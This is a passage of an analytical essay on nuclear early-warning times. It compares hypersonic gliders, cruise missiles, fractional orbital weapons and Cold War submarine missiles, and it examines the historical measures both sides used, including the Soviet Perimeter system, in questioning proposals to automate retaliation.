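Radars farther forward, in Greenland or Alaska, might detect the glider earlier. But a glider passing straight over one of them at 6 kilometres per second would be in view for only about four and a half minutes, and it could give up some range to steer around the radar. In *Debating Conventional Prompt Global Strike*, Acton (2013) judged that early-warning radars would generally be ineffective against gliders, while advanced satellites could still give useful warning. He was considering American gliders aimed at other countries, but the same geometry applies to gliders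 aimed at the United States.

The delay in radar confirmation matters more than the five minutes saved in flight. The two-sensor rule requires this confirmation, which comes at about minute 10 for ICBMs but might not come until minute 22 of a glider's 25-minute flight. That would leave three minutes, less than the roughly seven that Minuteman missiles need to get clear. A president facing only gliders would have to ride out the attack or act on satellite data without radar confirmation.

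*Defense Technology Briefing Issue 18*, from the American Foreign Policy Council, a conservative research group, puts this argument more starkly. It warns that the United States would lose track of a hypersonic missile once its booster burned out, and would learn where it was going only on impact or seconds before. "Seconds" is too pessimistic for a high-flying glider near a working radar, but the point about missing confirmation is sound.

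Software might produce a better track from infrared data, but the radar confirmation would still be missing. Software could declare an attack real on infrared data alone only if the rules no longer required a second sensor, and a human analyst could then do the same.

The small number of gliders also limits the danger. Russia announced its first two missiles with Avangard gliders in December 2019. According to the Congressional Research Service, each missile carries one glider, although it could carry six ordinary warheads, and some analysts expect Russia to deploy few of them. An attack big enough to destroy hundreds of silos would still consist mostly of ballistic warheads, which radars would detect at the usual time. A first strike would more plausibly use gliders against a few urgent targets, such as command posts, while the rest of the attack was still on its way.

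### Nobody can be sure where a glider is going

A glider, unlike a ballistic warhead, can turn away from its predicted target. It rolls to one side so that some of its lift pushes it sideways. Each turn reduces its speed and remaining range, but it has plenty of both until late in the flight.

Tracy and Wright think satellites would keep this uncertainty small. After the newer satellites lost sight of the glider, it could travel at most another 400 kilometres forward or 200 to the side, so the area it could reach would be about the size of Pennsylvania. Radars near the target would then detect it.

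That is true of the last stage, but a president needs to know the target sooner. Ten minutes before impact, the glider in the 8,100-kilometre case would be about 2,900 kilometres from its target and moving at roughly 5.5 kilometres per second. By the simplified formula, it would still have enough energy to fly 5,400 kilometres in a straight line. Even perfect tracking could not rule out a large part of North America as the target, and a better glider could reach a larger area. Faster analysis would not help much either, because the glider may not have made its last turn yet.

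A country might believe that it is the target when a glider is heading for its neighbour, a problem Acton calls destination ambiguity. Acton's (2013) summary of his longer study, *Silver Bullet?*, described gliders as impossible to track after the boost phase, which would make every risk of escalation worse. Tracy and Wright's later work gives good reason to doubt that gliders are impossible to track, at least for fast gliders and countries with modern satellites, but a glider that is being tracked can still turn towards a different target.

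If a president doesn't know the target of an attack, a decapitation strike is harder to rule out, which adds pressure to act. But the president also lacks information they would want before choosing a response, such as whether the attack was aimed at silos or cities, or at the United States at all.

### The new tracking satellites

The Pentagon is responding by putting many more infrared satellites closer to the Earth, from which dim objects look brighter. It has three programs, run by the Space Development Agency, the Missile Defense Agency and the Space Force's acquisition command. The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Missile Defense* (2025) reports that the Space Force set up a joint office in 2022 to coordinate them.

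*Pentagon launches six satellites to boost missile tracking capability* (Albon, 2024) reports that six of these newer trackers were launched together in February 2024. *Missile Defense Agency satellites track first hypersonic launch* (Albon, 2024) reports that the agency's satellites tracked a hypersonic test flight for the first time four months later. Because this was the first flight of an American test platform, on a schedule the operators knew, it shows that the sensors work but not how they would cope with a surprise.

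The larger network has been slow to deploy. In 2021, the Space Development Agency was planning 550 satellites with full global coverage by 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2021). It launched its first 21 operational satellites only in September 2025 and expected them to start being useful four to six months later (Albon, 2025, *Space Development Agency launches first operational satellites*). Another batch was launched from California in July 2026 after a pause in launches (Scully, 2026, *SpaceX Rocket Delivers Satellites for Military's New Missile Warning/Tracking System*). These launch figures overstate the number of trackers because the network also includes satellites that only relay data.

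That same month the agency ordered 36 more satellites for up to $1.75 billion. *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion* (Dinner, 2026) describes them as part of Golden Dome. They still have to be built. The full constellation is supposed to have at least 300 to 500 satellites. In February 2026, GAO's *Can DOD's Ambitious New Missile-Threat Tracking System Deliver?* (2026) described the program as behind schedule and over its first cost estimates.

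Once enough of these satellites are working, they should be able to follow a glider across the gap between burnout and the radar horizon. They would track it in the infrared, like the satellites already in high orbit. Comparing data from two infrared satellites can reveal faults in either one, but it does not provide the independent check that the two-sensor rule requires. The Pentagon would have to decide whether a continuous track from low orbit could substitute for radar.

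### Cruise missiles that fly slower than sound

The cruise missiles on Lowther and McGiffin's list pose almost the opposite problem. A subsonic missile like the Kh-102 flies at about 240 metres per second, so it takes nearly three hours to cover 2,500 kilometres. A country that detected the launch would have about six times as much warning as it gets for an ICBM.

A cruise missile is dangerous because it can escape detection. It is not launched on a large rocket, so it lacks the bright plume that warning satellites detect. Flying at an altitude of 50 metres, it is also hidden from a ground-level radar until it is 25 kilometres away, a distance it covers in less than two minutes.

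A radar on an aircraft sees much farther. At an altitude of 9 kilometres, its horizon for the same missile is about 360 kilometres away, which would give 25 minutes of warning. But the aircraft has to be in the right place, and its radar has to pick out a small, stealthy object against the ground. Acton argues that stealth is the main competitor to speed in attack planning, because a slow missile that nobody notices can surprise its target as well as a fast one can.

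The warning time for such a missile can therefore range from zero to three hours, depending on the sensors. Software that finds faint tracks in radar data could be useful. Faster assessment after detection would not help much, since saving two minutes hardly matters if the missile has been in view for an hour.

### The six-minute missile

The six-minute flight time that Lowther and McGiffin quote from Rich Moore had already appeared in Defense One's *Concerns mount over spread of hypersonic technology* (2017), for cruise missiles launched from aircraft. Space Symposium 365's *Strikes in Ukraine Spotlight U.S., European Deficits in Hypersonic Arms Race* uses the same figure for warning time, saying a 2017 RAND study found that leaders might have as little as six minutes to react, about a quarter of the warning for an ICBM. The American Foreign Policy Council (2019) quotes a RAND radar comparison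 for a missile with a range of 3,000 kilometres. If the six minutes come from that comparison, then "a quarter" compares a medium-range weapon with an intercontinental one, and some of the difference is due to the shorter distance. A six-minute warning is plausible, since a glider at an altitude of 30 kilometres comes over the radar horizon about 620 kilometres away and, at 1.7 kilometres per second, would arrive six minutes later.

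A hypersonic cruise missile flying at Mach 5 (about 1.5 kilometres per second) covers 540 kilometres in six minutes. Its engine works best at altitudes of roughly 20 to 30 kilometres, and at 25 kilometres it is above the horizon of a radar 560 kilometres away. A radar near the target could in principle track a missile launched from 540 kilometres away for nearly the whole cruise. The warning time is short mainly because the missile is launched so close to its target.

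Some missiles of this type may approach at lower altitudes. DIACC's *Hypersonic Aircraft* gives an example in which a radar first detects Russia's 3M22 Zircon at 65 kilometres. Even at Mach 5, that leaves 43 seconds, which is too little time for a president to act and barely enough to fire an interceptor.

Missiles with a longer range give more warning time. Acton expected the cruise missiles that the US Air Force was researching in 2013 to have ranges below 1,500 kilometres, a distance that takes about 17 minutes to cover at Mach 5. An ordinary ballistic missile is just as quick over 540 kilometres.

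### Shorter distances in Europe, South Asia and Korea

That last comparison is easy to check because the Earth is nearly flat over short distances, so a ballistic missile on a minimum-energy trajectory takes about √(2D/g) to arrive, where D is the distance and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The table uses this formula for the three shorter distances and the full orbital calculation for the longest. The ballistic times don't include the extra time the rocket needs to get up to speed, which might be a minute or so.

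| Example | Distance | Ballistic missile | Cruise missile at Mach 5 | Subsonic cruise missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyongyang to Seoul | 195 km | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Kaliningrad to Berlin | 530 km | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Islamabad to New Delhi | 690 km | 6 minutes | 8 minutes | 48 minutes |
| The DF-17's longest range | 2,000 km | 12 minutes | 22 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |

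A missile flying at Mach 5 arrives sooner than a ballistic missile only over distances shorter than about 460 kilometres, and then by about a minute. To match a ballistic missile's flight time over 2,000 kilometres, a glider would have to average about 2.8 kilometres per second from launch to impact. A ballistic missile could also shorten its flight time by flying a depressed trajectory. Wright and Tracy argue that the fair comparison for a glider is with other weapons that could do the same job, including ballistic warheads that can manoeuvre near the end of their flight.

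The radar problem is also smaller over short distances. A glider at 40 kilometres is visible from about 710 kilometres away, so on a flight from Islamabad to New Delhi, a radar near the target could follow it almost from the start of the glide. Gliders gain most from the horizon on flights of a few thousand kilometres or more, while low-flying cruise missiles benefit from it at any distance.

Neighbouring rivals therefore already have less warning than the 16 minutes that Blair's sequence takes from first detection to the end of deliberation. In Korea or South Asia, the second premise, that people have too little time to understand a warning and respond before impact, is close to true for ballistic missiles that have been in service for decades. A government there that wanted to launch on warning would have had a reason to automate long before anyone deployed a glide vehicle.

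## Trajectory calculations for fractional orbital weapons

Over intercontinental distances, orbital weapons cut warning time the most. A fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) puts a warhead into low orbit, then uses a small braking rocket to bring it down. Between Russia and the United States, a glider saves about five minutes compared with an ordinary ICBM, and an orbital weapon saves about ten. If the attacker could pass the weapon off as a satellite, the defender might have as little as four minutes' notice.

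### The Soviet system

In the early 1960s, American and Soviet planners considered keeping nuclear weapons permanently in orbit, from which a warhead could come down within minutes of a command. They lost interest because missiles in silos and submarines were easier to control and maintain. The United States had given up studying orbital bombardment by 1965, but Soviet engineers went on to build a weapon that would enter orbit only when Moscow wanted to use it.

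The fractional orbital system's main purpose was to get around American radars, which faced north because ballistic missiles would come over the Arctic. The southern route is about 30,000 kilometres long, too far for a ballistic missile, but an object in orbit can fly any distance. At the orbital speed of 7.8 kilometres per second, the trip would take more than an hour, twice as long as an ICBM flight, so the surprise would come from the direction of the attack. The first Defense Support Program satellite did not fly until 1970, so a launch before then that the radars missed might have gone unnoticed.

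American intelligence followed the Soviet tests closely. *Tests of Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS)*, a State Department memo Hughes wrote after the eleventh test, traced the program to December 1965. The first three flights stayed below orbit, and the first two orbital attempts, in 1966, failed. Nine more launches followed between January and October 1967, according to a history by the Federation of American Scientists. American planners expected the weapon to arrive ahead of an ICBM attack and hit bomber bases before the aircraft could take off.

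Wright and Fetter date the flight tests to 1966–71 and the start of service to 1968. The Soviet Union built 18 silos for the missile and activated the first unit in August 1969, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War*. In response, the United States built a large south-facing radar in Florida, which started operating the same year and is still in use. The United States added two more radars in Georgia and Texas in the 1980s but shut them down in 1995.

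The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. Moscow argued that the treaty did not cover a weapon that never completed an orbit. In *Taking LEO Off the Board*, a study of Russian thinking about war in space, Stein (2026) writes that President Johnson's administration accepted this reading, and that the weapon was too inaccurate to threaten the American deterrent. Later treaties did more to end the Soviet program. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the defences that the weapon was meant to avoid, and the 1979 SALT II treaty banned fractional orbital missiles by name, although neither side ratified it. The Soviet Union began dismantling the system in 1982.

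### What China tested in 2021

In October 2021 the Financial Times reported that China had flown something similar. According to American intelligence sources cited in *China Tested Hypersonic Capability, U.S. Says* (Bugos, 2021), a rocket carried a nuclear-capable glide vehicle into low orbit on 27 July, and the vehicle circled the globe and came down within two dozen miles of its target. The newspaper later reported that the vehicle had released a projectile during its flight (Bugos, *Chinese Hypersonic Glider Said to Fire Projectile*, 2022).

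China's foreign ministry denied testing a missile and said the flight was a trial of a reusable spacecraft. The War Zone's *China's Claim That Its Fractional Orbital Bombardment System Was A Spaceplane Test* objected that the ministry was describing a July launch, whereas the Financial Times had dated the weapon test to August. That objection is weaker if the weapon test was on 27 July, though China could have made two flights that month. NPR's *Behind murky claim of a new hypersonic missile test* (2021) describes a more suggestive clue. The maker of the Long March 2C rocket announced its 77th launch in July and its 79th in late August, but the 78th seemed to be missing. The gap suggests a secret launch but doesn't show what the rocket carried.

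The flight path does not show whether the 2021 flight tested a weapon or a spaceplane either, because a spaceplane returning from orbit is also a hypersonic glider. Stein, Lewis and LaFoy (2021) made this point in the podcast *A Fractional Orbital Bombardment System with a Hypersonic Glide Vehicle*, recorded soon after the news broke. Wright and Fetter add that China had already flown a spaceplane in September 2020, so its ability to carry out the 2021 flight was no surprise. Whatever the flight was for, Chinese engineers could apply what they learned to a weapon. The Pentagon's 2024 report on China's military said China was "probably" developing a fractional orbital system.

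The test flight covered about 40,000 kilometres in more than 100 minutes, according to Pentagon figures cited by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*. That is roughly once around the Earth and over three times the flight time of an ICBM, so the test did not demonstrate a fast attack. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues are more concerned about the end of such a flight, when an orbiting weapon could release a manoeuvring vehicle unexpectedly and leave little time to detect it.

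A glider is a poor choice for an attacker who wants to strike quickly, though. Wright and Fetter calculate that it would lose more than a kilometre per second pulling out of its dive, and that a long glide would then add over 20 minutes to its flight. Partly for that reason, they leave gliders out of their main calculations and consider ordinary warheads.

### Ten minutes saved on the direct route

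Wright and Fetter compare three ways of sending a warhead from the Russian missile field at Vypolzovo to Washington over the Arctic:

| Path over 7,500 km | Flight time | Payload the same missile can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-energy trajectory | About 30 minutes | 100% |
| Depressed trajectory | About 21 minutes | 80% |
| Fractional orbit | About 18.5 minutes | 45%, including the braking rocket |

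Most of the time saved comes from staying low. The depressed trajectory saves nine minutes, and going into orbit saves only another two and a half. There is little left to gain, because covering 7,500 kilometres at orbital speed takes 16 minutes, not counting the time the missile takes to accelerate and the warhead takes to descend.

Wright and Fetter put an orbital attack into Blair's timeline, with the explosions at minute 20 instead of minute 30. The rocket's plume would be as bright as an ICBM's. If analysts recognised the booster as one that carries orbital weapons, staff could alert the president just as quickly. But leaders would then have about 10 minutes to get to safety or choose a response, compared with about 20 for an ICBM.

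The decision window shrinks even more in proportion. The earlier estimate for an ICBM attack was 8 to 19 minutes, so losing ten minutes leaves nine at most and, on the less favourable assumptions, none.

Radar confirmation also comes later. Early-warning radars can detect a warhead in a very low orbit only from about 1,000 kilometres away, a quarter of their usual range or less. Wright and Fetter put confirmation at about minute 15, compared with minute 10 for an ICBM. Even then, nobody could accurately predict the target until the braking rocket had finished firing, which might be two minutes before impact.

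Wright and Fetter conclude that an attacker still could not be confident of preventing retaliation, because the United States would have enough time to launch a response. That conclusion is reasonable for retaliation as a whole but less convincing for silo missiles that are themselves under attack. If those missiles need seven minutes to get clear, as the 1975 RAND figure suggests, the president would have to order their launch by minute 13, but the two-sensor rule would not allow it until minute 15.

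In an attack on command posts, the president would have to send the launch order before the posts were destroyed, but crews could launch afterwards because their silos would not yet be under fire. The president would have up to five minutes after radar confirmation. That is very little time, but it could be enough, particularly if the president had settled on a response earlier in the crisis.

### Why an attacker would pay for it in warheads

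The last column of the table shows why a massive orbital attack on the silos is unlikely. A missile has to reach 7.8 kilometres per second to put its payload into orbit, compared with 6.3 for the normal arc to Washington. The extra speed reduces the payload it can carry, and the braking rocket takes up part of what remains. Wright and Fetter calculate that over 10,000 kilometres, a missile could deliver only a third to a half of the warhead mass it could on a normal trajectory. A country that wanted to destroy hundreds of silos would have to build two or three times as many missiles to save ten minutes.

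Wright and Fetter think the most likely reason to accept this penalty is to get past missile defences. An orbital warhead can fly too low for the interceptors that the United States keeps for long-range missiles. In their example, an orbital path cuts the number of warheads to a third but guarantees that every one gets through, so it is worth using only if the defence would stop more than two-thirds of ordinary warheads. A country that expects its decoys to fool the defence has little reason to use an orbital path.

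On this view, an orbital weapon might make a crisis calmer. A government that was sure its retaliation would get through would feel less need to build more missiles. But the weapon becomes dangerous if it also makes a surprise attack possible.

Russian behaviour fits the missile-defence explanation fairly well. In 2018 President Putin presented several weapons meant to defeat American defences, including the Sarmat, a large ICBM that he said could attack over either pole. Russia announced a second successful test of the Sarmat on 12 May 2026. Stein describes the missile as a revival of the Soviet approach and expects Golden Dome to give Russian planners more reason to invest in such weapons.

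### The case that the real target is early warning

A more alarming interpretation appears in a Financial Times essay that the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, republished on its website in early 2022. It presents China's orbital test and Russia's new missiles as parts of a "system of systems" for defeating American early warning, along with satellites that can approach and disable American ones and cyberattacks on the networks that carry the data. The essay warns that, used together, these would leave the United States "blind" to an attack.

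Fractional orbital weapons evade or delay radar detection, but warning satellites would still detect the launch. To blind the defender, a country would also have to attack the satellites, which would help an ordinary ICBM too.

Stein finds that Soviet planners intended to destroy American satellites at the start of a nuclear war, and that Russia has been working on a space-based nuclear weapon that could destroy large numbers of satellites in low orbit. These would include the new satellites that the Pentagon is counting on to track gliders. Such an attack would also damage Russia's own satellites, and it would be hard to interpret as anything but the start of a war. Leaders would have less information about the missiles that followed, but they would know to expect an attack.

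Flight direction is another reason for caution. The Defense Intelligence Agency (2025), in a chart of missile threats prepared for Golden Dome, notes that an orbital weapon can have a much shorter flight than an ICBM if it travels in the same direction, or can fly over the South Pole to avoid early warning. It cannot do both on one flight, since the fast route passes the northern radars, and the southern route takes more than an hour and passes the radar in Florida.

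In published calculations for intercontinental attacks, the orbital weapon saves about twice as much time as the hypersonic glider. Advocates of missile defence sometimes associate these weapons with the wrong problems. *Why Golden Dome for America*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes compressed decision timelines to hypersonic missiles and lists China's orbital system among the weapons designed to evade defences.

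### How many there might be

The Defense Intelligence Agency's May 2025 chart shows no fractional orbital weapons in service. The agency expects China to have 60 by 2035, out of 700 ICBMs, and Russia to have fewer than 12, out of 400. In March 2026 American intelligence officials projected that more than 16,000 missiles of all kinds could threaten the United States by 2035, according to the Washington Examiner's *Missile threat to grow exponentially over the next decade*. Fractional orbital weapons would make up less than half a per cent of that total.

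The agency's long-range forecasts about China deserve some scepticism. Kristensen and colleagues recall that it projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and later more than 460 by 2020. The Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s. China's arsenal has grown much faster since then, and Kristensen and colleagues put it at about 620 warheads. The new forecast could therefore be wrong in either direction.

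If the forecast is roughly right, most orbital weapons will belong to China, which is farther away than Russia. The 18.5-minute flight starts in western Russia. The same calculation gives about 24 minutes over 10,000 kilometres, a more typical distance for a Chinese missile. That is still around ten minutes less than an ICBM would take, but it gives the president several more minutes than a Russian launch would. Missiles from submarines near the American coast would be faster than either and might arrive in 15 minutes. Orbital weapons are attractive because they can be launched from home, whereas a submarine that comes so close risks detection.

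### A weapon disguised as a satellite launch

All these times assume that the United States recognises the launch as an attack. Wright and Fetter also consider an attacker who puts a few warheads on a space rocket and disguises the flight as an ordinary satellite launch. Warning teams see such launches constantly and rule them out as attacks within minutes. The first visible sign of an attack would then be the engine burn that brings the weapons down.

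By this calculation, that burn would come only 4 to 9 minutes before impact. These figures are upper limits on warning time, because satellites also fire their engines to change orbit, and analysts might need time to realise that this burn was different. In Blair's timeline, staff take three to eight minutes after the first satellite detection to reach the president. The weapons might therefore land before staff reached the president if there were four minutes' warning, or just as the briefing was starting if there were nine.

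For the United States, this is the clearest case in which people would not have enough time to understand a warning and respond. Machine-speed assessment may not solve the problem. Before the deorbit burn, sensor data may not distinguish the weapon from a satellite, and no country has developed the technical means to tell whether a satellite carries a nuclear warhead. Software might, however, detect something unusual about the launch itself. After the burn, software might save a few minutes of analysis, but officials would still have to find, brief and persuade the president. To issue a retaliatory order reliably within four minutes, the United States would have to automate the order as well as the assessment.

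Wright and Fetter think a government would consider such an attack only if it believed that an American nuclear strike was already coming. It might then hope that killing the president and most possible successors would prevent, weaken or delay retaliation. But most of the American arsenal would survive, and the attacker could not know whether someone with the authority to use it had survived too.

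The attack would also be hard to hide. Countries usually publish a notice to aircraft two or three days before a space launch, so a rocket that went up without one during a crisis would attract attention. Several launches in quick succession would also look suspicious, which limits how many weapons an attacker could launch. The weapons would have to stay in space for hours to achieve the shortest warning times, giving the other side longer to become suspicious. Spies or intercepted messages might expose the plan before launch.

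Wright and Fetter acknowledge that the notices are a weaker safeguard than they appear. Space launches are often delayed, so a late schedule change is not unusual in itself. The United States also cannot treat every launch as a possible attack without being in a constant state of alarm.

An attacker would also have doubts about whether its warheads would survive reentry. A warhead coming down from orbit spends longer in the atmosphere than one on a normal ballistic trajectory and, in Wright and Fetter's calculations, absorbs more than one and a half times as much heat. Testing a long-range missile on a depressed trajectory would provide some relevant experience, but neither China nor Russia is known to have done so. Russia may still have useful data from the Soviet orbital tests. A government might conclude from computer models that its existing warheads would survive, but to prove it, it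 would have to bring one down from orbit, and the United States would probably detect the test.

### What Wright and Fetter would do about it

They worry that fear of a disguised attack could be harmful even if nobody ever attempted one. A country that expected only a few minutes' warning might shorten its procedures in a crisis, and a rival might see this as preparation for a strike.

One proposal is for the United States, Russia and China to ban flight tests of warheads that would demonstrate a fractional orbital capability. Other countries could probably detect a test, so cheating would be difficult, and the absence of tests would offer some reassurance. A ban would not stop a government desperate enough to use an untested weapon. The three countries could also agree to give strict advance notice of satellite launches during a crisis. The United States might also announce that it would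 shoot down any satellite launched without two days' notice, although carrying out that threat against a harmless satellite could make the crisis worse.

The remaining proposal is to ensure that the United States could retaliate even if the president were killed. In a severe crisis, it could move a presidential successor to a secure place from which that person could order a strike, as it reportedly does during the State of the Union address. Officials would brief the successor beforehand on what to do if the other leaders were killed. This would deter an attacker only if the attacker believed that such a successor existed but did not know where that person was. The United States could do this without an agreement with Russia or China.

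## The historical record of short warning in the Cold War

From the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each station missiles within about 15 minutes' flight of the other's capital. An intercontinental glider takes longer than that today, and so does an orbital weapon unless the attacker disguises it as a satellite. Lowther and McGiffin concede this history in outline. Declassified documents and later calculations add details, including some times shorter than the 15 minutes they give for submarine missiles.

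The figures below for Soviet submarine missiles come from the CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982), a memo released in 1999 with passages removed. Gronlund and Wright's *Depressed Trajectory SLBMs* (1992) models the American Trident II, then the most advanced submarine missile in service. *Minuteman Trajectory Simulation* (2016) models a full-range flight of an early American ICBM, whose warhead begins to re-enter the atmosphere just over 35 minutes after launch.

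| Weapon | Distance | Flight time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomber, 1950s | Intercontinental | Hours | Historical account |
| Minuteman I | Full range | Over 35 minutes | Simulation |
| Trident II, normal path | 7,400 km | 29 minutes | Computer model |
| Soviet SS-N-18 submarine missile | 2,700 to 3,000 km | 13 to 15 minutes | Intelligence estimate |
| Soviet SS-N-8 submarine missile | 2,300 km | 13 minutes | Intelligence estimate |
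| Trident II, normal path | 1,850 km | 12.5 minutes | Computer model |
| Trident II, depressed trajectory | 3,000 km | 10 minutes | Computer model |
| Trident II, depressed trajectory | 1,850 km | 7 minutes | Computer model |

In Blair's timeline, the president deliberates until minute 17. A warhead from an SS-N-8, which entered service in 1973, would have exploded during that discussion if the missile had been fired from nearby. A warhead that took seven minutes to arrive might have exploded before staff got the president on the line.

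### Soviet submarines came close, then moved away

Soviet missile submarines of the late 1960s carried the SS-N-6, which had a maximum range of about 2,400 kilometres. The submarines had to make long voyages to get within range, and American anti-submarine forces could detect them on the way. The SS-N-8 could fly 7,800 kilometres, so submarines carrying it could stay near home, where the rest of the Soviet navy could protect them.

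A missile fired from there takes about half an hour to arrive. American warning time therefore got longer during the 1970s for a growing part of the Soviet submarine force. The CIA analysts thought Soviet planners cared more about keeping the submarines safe than about striking fast, and expected this to continue through the 1980s, though they thought Moscow might move a few submarines closer to hit urgent targets. Lowther and McGiffin's history leaves out this increase in warning time and describes only decreases.

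Submarines also could not fire all their missiles at once. The CIA estimated that a submarine with 12 missiles took four to five minutes to launch them all, and one with 16 took six to seven. To land many warheads at the same time, Moscow would have needed more submarines near the coast, each firing a few missiles, and a larger group would have been easier to notice.

Mixing fast and slow missiles created another difficulty for an attacker. If submarines and ICBM crews fired together, the first submarine warheads would explode at about minute 13, giving the defender proof of an attack some 17 minutes before the ICBM warheads arrived. If the ICBM crews fired first so that everything landed together, satellites would detect their missiles at the usual time. An attack that opened with gliders or orbital weapons would face the same problem, with a gap of five or ten minutes. But the proof is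 useful only if someone with the authority to respond survives and can send an order.

### Depressed trajectories and the bomber bases

A long-range missile fired over a short distance has energy to spare for a depressed trajectory. In the method that the CIA analysts and Gronlund and Wright both considered most practical, the missile climbs steeply through the thick air, then pitches down and uses its remaining fuel to flatten its path. This avoids overstressing the missile.

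A flatter path cuts a submarine missile's flight over 1,850 kilometres from 12.5 minutes to about 7. Gronlund and Wright compared that with the time the United States needed to respond. Bombers waiting on the runway needed 7 to 10 minutes from the missile's launch to get into the air. Launching ICBMs in reply would have taken about 10 minutes even with no time spent deciding, and radar confirmation would probably not have arrived by then.

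Missiles in silos would have been fairly safe from such an attack, though. In the model, a warhead's error along its path is 1.3 to 2.4 kilometres, at least ten times the error on a normal full-range flight. That is accurate enough to disable parked aircraft, since a warhead of 100 to 500 kilotons can do so from 4 to 10 kilometres away. To destroy hardened targets such as silos, the attacker would need a warhead that could steer itself.

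The CIA analysts doubted that the Soviet Union could do any of this in 1982. They had never seen a Soviet submarine missile fly such a path, and they believed that the guidance, the submarines' fire-control systems and the warheads would all need changes. The designers of one warhead seemed to allow its interior to warm by no more than 5 degrees Celsius during re-entry, but the analysts calculated that it would warm by 57 degrees on a shallow path. They were also confident that they would notice the flight tests.

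Ten years later, Gronlund and Wright concluded that existing American and former Soviet missiles could attack bomber bases up to about 2,000 kilometres away, and possibly 3,000. An attacker might have needed a new, faster booster to reach the bombers based farthest inland.

Gronlund and Wright thought submarines at sea would survive an attack by fast missiles, so such missiles would not make a disarming first strike possible. They worried more that a country that felt threatened would commit itself to launching on warning, or give its leaders less time to decide in a crisis. They proposed a ban on test flights that stayed too low, on faster boosters and on manoeuvring warheads. Earlier attempts to limit such missiles had failed.

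### Pershing II as Moscow saw it

In late 1983 the United States began deploying Pershing II ballistic missiles in West Germany. They had a range of about 1,800 kilometres. Gronlund and Wright's figure for a similar distance suggests that a full-range flight would take 11 or 12 minutes on a normal trajectory. Accounts of the period often give six to eight minutes, but to cover the full range in that time, the missile would need a trajectory about as flat as the depressed one Gronlund and Wright modelled.

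American officials said the Pershing II could not reach Moscow, but Soviet officials did not trust the stated range. The missile's accuracy was also alarming. Its warhead could steer itself near the end of its flight, so it could threaten hardened command bunkers that a submarine missile on a depressed trajectory would probably miss.

*Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a page on the journalist David Hoffman's website, dates the Soviet fear of decapitation to the time of Leonid Brezhnev, who died a year before the first Pershing II missiles arrived. Geography made this fear worse. Pavel Podvig, a physicist who studies Russian nuclear forces, points out that the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, had no radars far beyond its borders. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), he argues that this made launch on warning extremely risky for Moscow, and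 that early-warning satellites did not give it more time to decide.

### How both sides bought time

Both countries dealt with short warning mainly by protecting their forces and commanders and extending their sensor coverage, rather than by trying to judge attacks faster. Until autumn 1991 the United States usually kept about 30 per cent of its bombers on runway alert, and in a crisis it could have spread them across roughly 75 extra bases. From 1961 to 1990 the Air Force kept a command aircraft called Looking Glass in the air around the clock, with a general on board who could take over if an attack destroyed the headquarters on the ground. New satellites and radars covered more of the possible attack routes. The Navy also put missiles on submarines that an attacker could not expect to find, although they may not always stay hidden.

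American presidents also delegated authority in advance. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, military commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He calls this the American version of a doomsday machine. The arrangement left the judgement to humans, but they were unelected, and it gave more people the power to start a nuclear war by mistake.

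In the second half of the 1960s, a high-level Soviet commission recommended riding out an attack before retaliating, and the leadership rejected launch on warning. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, so Soviet planners expected many of their missiles to survive. Later planners were prepared to retaliate even after losing most of a force. In one document that Podvig cites, they assumed that only 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could destroy 80 targets in the United States.

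Soviet designers built this delay into the command system. In peacetime the equipment was physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the warning system reported an attack, the leaders would confer and could send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order without giving one. The General Staff, the military's central command, would then wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Leaders could therefore send the preliminary command on doubtful evidence and still decide not to fire.

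From the early 1980s, the Soviet Union moved towards launching its missiles while an attack was still under way. It strengthened its silos so that missiles could launch even after nearby silos had been hit. But the launch procedure still relied on detecting the first explosions.

The last remedy was the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including Pershing II. Lowther and McGiffin treat it as proof that threatening an opponent with short warning brings it to the negotiating table. The order of events only partly supports this. Soviet negotiators walked out when the first American missiles arrived in 1983, and agreement took another four years and a new Soviet leader. The treaty ended in August 2019, the month Lowther and McGiffin published their article.

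Machines also had a part in judging attacks. In *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019), Leonid Ryabikhin, a Russian arms-control researcher who served in the Soviet air force, writes that designers wanted as much automation as possible in the Soviet warning network. He says software set the threat level by itself, and an operator who disagreed had to object through a separate channel. The satellite system originally let operators look at the picture as well, but the designers later removed that option. They argued that experts had written and tested the software, whereas operators had less training and could be swayed by their emotions.

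Podvig describes operators checking the satellite picture during a false alarm in 1983, so either the change came later or the two accounts conflict. In any case, Moscow could tolerate an automated alarm because it did not have to act on one immediately.

### Perimeter

The closest precedent for Lowther and McGiffin's proposal is Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" of their title. Blair published an early account of it in 1993, drawing on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. American officials confirmed key details. He described this sequence:

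1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a message to a radio station near Moscow. It includes part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and without it the station cannot act alone.
2. Equipment at the station monitors whether contact with the General Staff has broken off and whether nuclear weapons have exploded nearby.
3. If both have happened, the equipment puts together a launch order and sends it through a buried antenna to command rockets up to about 970 kilometres away.
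4. The command rockets take off and broadcast the order during a flight of about 30 minutes over the missile fields. The missiles there can launch without any action by their crews.

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked a test of this arrangement without at first recognising it. A command rocket launched from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed an order by radio to a missile in Kazakhstan, which launched 40 minutes after the rocket and flew to Kamchatka. The launches are good evidence that the relay worked, but tracking data could not show how much the people at the station had to decide.

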